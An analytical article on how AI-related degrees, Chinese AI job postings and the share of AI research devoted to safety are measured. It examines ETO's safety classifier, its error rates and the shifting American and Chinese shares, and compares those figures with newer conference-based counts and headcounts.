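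"AI-related" is a broad label here, covering computer science, electrical engineering, cybersecurity and nanotechnology. This matters because CNBC cited one of the snapshots in an article about AI-specific degrees. CSET's *Colleges are touting AI degree programs* (2024) notes the March 2024 citation and gives the 120% figure, which means the snapshot was the first one. Very little of the 120% growth can have come from degrees in AI itself, because only five American colleges offered an undergraduate major in it in 2021, according to Entrepreneur's *Colleges Want Students to Sign Up for Degree Programs*. There are now at least 74 such majors.

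The notice also counts associate degrees, which usually take two years, as part of the growth. But CSET's second snapshot, *The Dynamic Face of AI Pre-Baccalaureate Credentials*, found that AI-related associate degrees fell by 19% over the decade, while certificates that take less than a year more than doubled.

The fourth snapshot shows that Black students earned 76% more AI-related bachelor's degrees in 2021 than in 2011, but their share fell from over 9% to 7.5% because other students' numbers grew faster. At the doctoral level their number doubled, but only from 76 to 159. CSET's *Expanding the Reach* adds that historically Black colleges awarded about 15% of Black students' AI-related bachelor's degrees in 2021, down from 21%.

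### Demand for AI workers in China

Abdulla was also third of six authors on an earlier report about the Chinese job market, *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson et al., 2022). The team collected 10.1 million postings from four Chinese job boards in spring 2021, removed duplicates to leave 6.8 million, and used a machine learning model to sort these by occupation.

About 31% of the postings fell into the AI workforce, which the team defined to include anyone who could work on an AI product with a little training, from software developers to sales engineers and purchasing agents. The team also searched the technical postings for AI terms such as "machine learning" and "robotics" and found about 58,000, less than 1% of all 6.8 million postings. This second figure is much closer to how many employers were hiring for AI.

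Of the computing job postings that included an AI term, 17% required a graduate degree, compared with 4% of all computing postings. In *Assessing China's AI Workforce*, a follow-up that used postings from the same period, Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise (2023) found that more than three-quarters of AI postings were in three regions, around Shanghai, Beijing and the Pearl River Delta.

Gehlhaus and colleagues warn against most direct comparisons with the United States, because American job data come from a broader range of sources. Their sample also leans towards junior jobs, with nearly 80% of postings asking for five years of experience or less. They suggest Chinese employers fill many senior posts through referrals and personal networks, so job boards probably miss much of the demand for researchers like those in *Voices of Innovation*.

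## How much AI research is about safety

ETO published its first count of AI safety research in April 2024, after Abdulla had left CSET, and updated it in 2025. Neither edition names an author.

Both editions put safety at only about 2% of AI research. The figures come from the Research Almanac, which ETO launched in May 2023. To produce them, ETO had to define AI safety research and find it among more than a million AI articles.

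### What ETO counts as safety

CSET trained its general AI classifier on arXiv's subject labels. But none of the leading repositories has a label for AI safety, so ETO defined AI safety research itself, as work on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, under real-world conditions.

This broad definition of safety research includes work on aligning AI with human values and on monitoring and controlling AI systems. It also includes work on explaining how a model reaches its decisions, removing racial bias from a credit-scoring algorithm, or helping an image classifier cope with blurry pictures.

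The side effects have to be direct, so an article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments doesn't count. An argument that utilitarianism is the best moral theory for AI developers to adopt doesn't count either, although a method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values probably would. ETO also leaves out research agendas, studies of AI safety research, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning and most policy research.

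ETO calls the definition "broad by design" and warns that people who worry mainly about long-term risks may have a different body of work in mind.

### Training and testing the classifier

ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as relevant to AI safety or not, according to ETO's documentation for the merged corpus. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the same articles, and their labels matched ETO's 75% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two people who each picked 30% of the articles at random would agree on about 58% of them.

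To get more training data, ETO wrote 83 simple rules, most of which checked for keywords or other patterns in an article's title, abstract, venue or date. A single rule is often wrong, but software can combine the rules' results into a provisional label for an article nobody has read. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles, trained a classifier on the provisional labels and tested it on the hand-labelled articles it had set aside.

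The classifier had a precision of 73% and a recall of 80%, both lower than for CSET's general AI classifier. At those rates, it would count about 109 safety articles in a set that contained 100, with 80 correct and 29 wrong. An overcount of 9% would be quite tolerable for a topic this vague.

The test articles were not typical of AI research. ETO also reports an average F1 score of 82.5% across the safety and non-safety articles, and its scores are consistent with each other only if about 31% of the test articles were about safety. Among all AI articles, the share is roughly a tenth of that. Non-safety articles therefore outnumber safety articles by far more than they did in the test, so even a low rate of wrongly flagged articles can distort the count.

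Suppose there are 100,000 AI articles and 2,000 of them are about safety. A classifier finds 80% of these, or 1,600. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 98,000, that adds 980 articles. The count is then 2,580, which is 29% too high, and 38% of the articles counted are not about safety. If the classifier wrongly flags 3%, the count is 4,540, more than double the true number.

These errors can also understate growth. If AI research doubles to 200,000 articles while safety research quadruples to 8,000, the classifier with the 1% error rate counts 8,320 safety articles, only 3.2 times the earlier count.

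The real classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the test articles that weren't about safety. The rate must be much lower across AI research as a whole, because the classifier flags only 2% or 3% of all AI articles, rightly or wrongly. ETO drew some of its candidates from conferences and workshops related to safety, which probably made the test unusually hard. It also means the test can't show how accurate the published count is.

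Reading a random sample of the flagged articles would give a much better idea. Outsiders can do this because ETO has released its safety labels for articles in OpenAlex, a free index of research, since April 2024. ETO's documentation for these labels describes monthly updates.

### The two editions and the latest figures

The first edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017 to 2022. The second, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered 2018 to 2023, and ETO's current Almanac page covers 2019 to 2024.

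| | First edition, 2017–22 | Second edition, 2018–23 | Current Almanac, 2019–24 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| Share of AI research | about 2% | about 2% | about 3% |
| Share with American authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Share with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| American share of most cited tenth | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of most cited tenth | 20% | 18% | 16% |

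The first two figures in the last column are estimates. The Almanac lists 11,829 American safety articles and puts them at 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles.

Safety research grew by 315% over the first period, so researchers published 4.15 times as many safety articles in 2022 as in 2017. It grew by 312% over the second period. Both figures work out at about 33% a year. AI research as a whole grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022, or about 17% a year.

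Safety articles are also cited more often, averaging 33 citations in the first edition and 28 in the second, compared with 16 for AI articles in general both times. The fall to 28 may only mean that more of the safety articles were new, since ETO reports an especially big jump in their number in 2023.

### Why 2% is a rough figure

The first edition's figure of 2% is a little low even by ETO's own numbers. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles for the same years, and 30,000 safety articles is 2.5% of that.

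The 2% figure is a single share for all six years, but safety's share must have nearly doubled in that time, since safety research grew 4.15-fold while AI research grew 2.21-fold. If both grew at steady rates, safety's share rose from about 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022. The 2% figure was therefore already out of date when ETO published it, at least under ETO's definition.

The broad definition pushes the figure up. *Whose Safety?*, a 2026 study by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, compared its own narrow definition, which centres on highly capable AI systems, with an earlier classification that also counted robustness and uncertainty in ordinary models. Of the 1,882 papers classed as safety in the earlier work, only 27% met the narrow definition. If the same proportion held for ETO's articles, safety would make up less than 1% of AI research from 2019 to 2024. This is only a rough guide, because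 the study's papers came from leading conferences.

### The falling American share

The American share of the most cited articles fell from 58% to 44% while Europe's rose from 15% to 17%, which cut the American lead from 43 points to 27. ETO's second edition understates this decline, describing it as a drop of "a couple percentage points" relative to European authors.

The change in wording between editions doesn't explain this. The first edition refers to "American authors" and the second to authors from American organisations, but ETO's documentation shows that the Almanac assigns articles by institution, and its change log doesn't mention a switch from nationality to institution.

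Revised data is a better explanation. The first edition's percentages imply about 12,000 American safety articles, and the second's imply about 13,500. Each edition covers six years, five of which are in both. If ETO had left the data for those five years unchanged, 2023 would have contributed about 17,000 safety articles, of which only about 14% were American. The American share can hardly have fallen from around 40% to 14% in one year, so ETO must have revised the data for earlier years. It may then have compared its new figures with recalculated old ones, which would make "a couple" accurate but confusing to anyone comparing the two editions.

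The latest figures also seem to have been revised. The Almanac now counts fewer American safety articles for 2019–24 than the second edition implied for 2018–23, even though it shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. In 2025, ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* described a new system for matching authors to institutions and warned that it had lowered some counts. ETO also removed Web of Science from its sources and lost about 7% of its publications, but found that the loss was fairly even across regions.

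Some of the decline is real, however. In the current data, China's annual output of safety articles grew by 365%, more than five times as fast as America's. If both grew at steady rates, Chinese researchers published about 2,100 safety articles in 2024 and American researchers about 2,500. Tsinghua University in Beijing now has more of the most cited articles than any other institution. Google had the most in the first edition and Carnegie Mellon in the second.

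### Safety as a share of each country's research

When the first edition came out, the news site Semafor reported that 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese ones. Dividing the Almanac's safety counts by ETO's totals for all AI research gives a similar gap for 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–24 | Share of the country's AI articles |
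|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 1.2% |

India's growth rate looks very high because the country started with so few articles, perhaps 65 in 2019. China's 1.5% could be too low or too high, depending on how much of the Chinese-language work that the Almanac omits is about safety.

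Semafor also objected to the whole exercise on the grounds that companies do safety work they never publish. OpenAI was not a major contributor in ETO's data, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that more and more of the company was thinking about safety. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in the current Almanac, where Baidu is tenth with 76.

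This secrecy is a good reason not to treat the number of articles as the amount of safety work. It is a weaker objection to the 2% figure, because companies also keep other research secret, and probably a larger share of it. A new way to make models more capable is worth money to competitors, while publishing safety research can improve a company's reputation. If a company had 10 safety projects and 90 others, and published 5 of the safety projects and 15 of the others, a quarter of its publications would be about safety but only a tenth of its research would be.

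Semafor pointed out that CSET had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent advocate of AI safety. A finding that the field is tiny could help such a funder argue for more safety funding. But ETO could have made the field look even smaller by using a narrower definition, which suggests it wasn't aiming for a small number.

### Newer counts of papers and people

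Safety research has grown much faster at leading conferences than in ETO's figures. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%.

The 6.4% is higher than ETO's share, despite the narrower definition, mostly because the two shares have different denominators. ETO divides by all English-language AI articles, including those in medical and engineering journals, where few people study AI safety. It counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine alone. Silva and Oduro divide by papers at a few selective conferences, where researchers work on the newest models. Their figure also covers a single recent year, while ETO's is an average over six years.

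Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because AI companies use something like it in their safety policies, and both researchers object to what it leaves out. Only 8 of the 2,182 papers they classed as safety mention race. ETO would count much of the research on racial bias as safety, whereas Silva and Oduro's scheme puts most of it under ethics.

The narrow definition doesn't pick out work on catastrophic risks well either. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. The largest topic was interpretability, which studies how models work internally and has many uses besides preventing catastrophes.

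In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in papers from a similar group of conferences, leaving out the specialist ethics ones. They counted work on discrimination and factual accuracy as safety research. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. That share rose by a third in three years, while the share Silva and Oduro found quadrupled in two, from 1.5% in 2023. Discrimination and accuracy were already popular subjects, so including them makes the starting share larger and its growth slower. Keyword searches can also pick up unrelated papers, since "alignment" sometimes means lining up two images.

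The steepest rise is in a count of safety papers at three machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which again used a narrow definition. The count rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. Much of this increase reflects the small starting number and the growth of the conferences. As a share of accepted papers, safety rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

Another approach is to count people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Of these, 600 work in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The estimate includes 20 staff at CSET itself.

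Readers of the analysis pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. It lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. It lists 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the most relevant topics. More seriously, the estimate covers people at organisations known for AI safety and misses most academics who study it elsewhere.

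The current Almanac total works out at about 9,400 safety articles a year, or nearly 16 for each of the 600 technical staff. Those staff can't have written most of the articles. Many were probably written by university researchers who work on robustness, bias or explainability and would never appear on a list of AI safety organisations.
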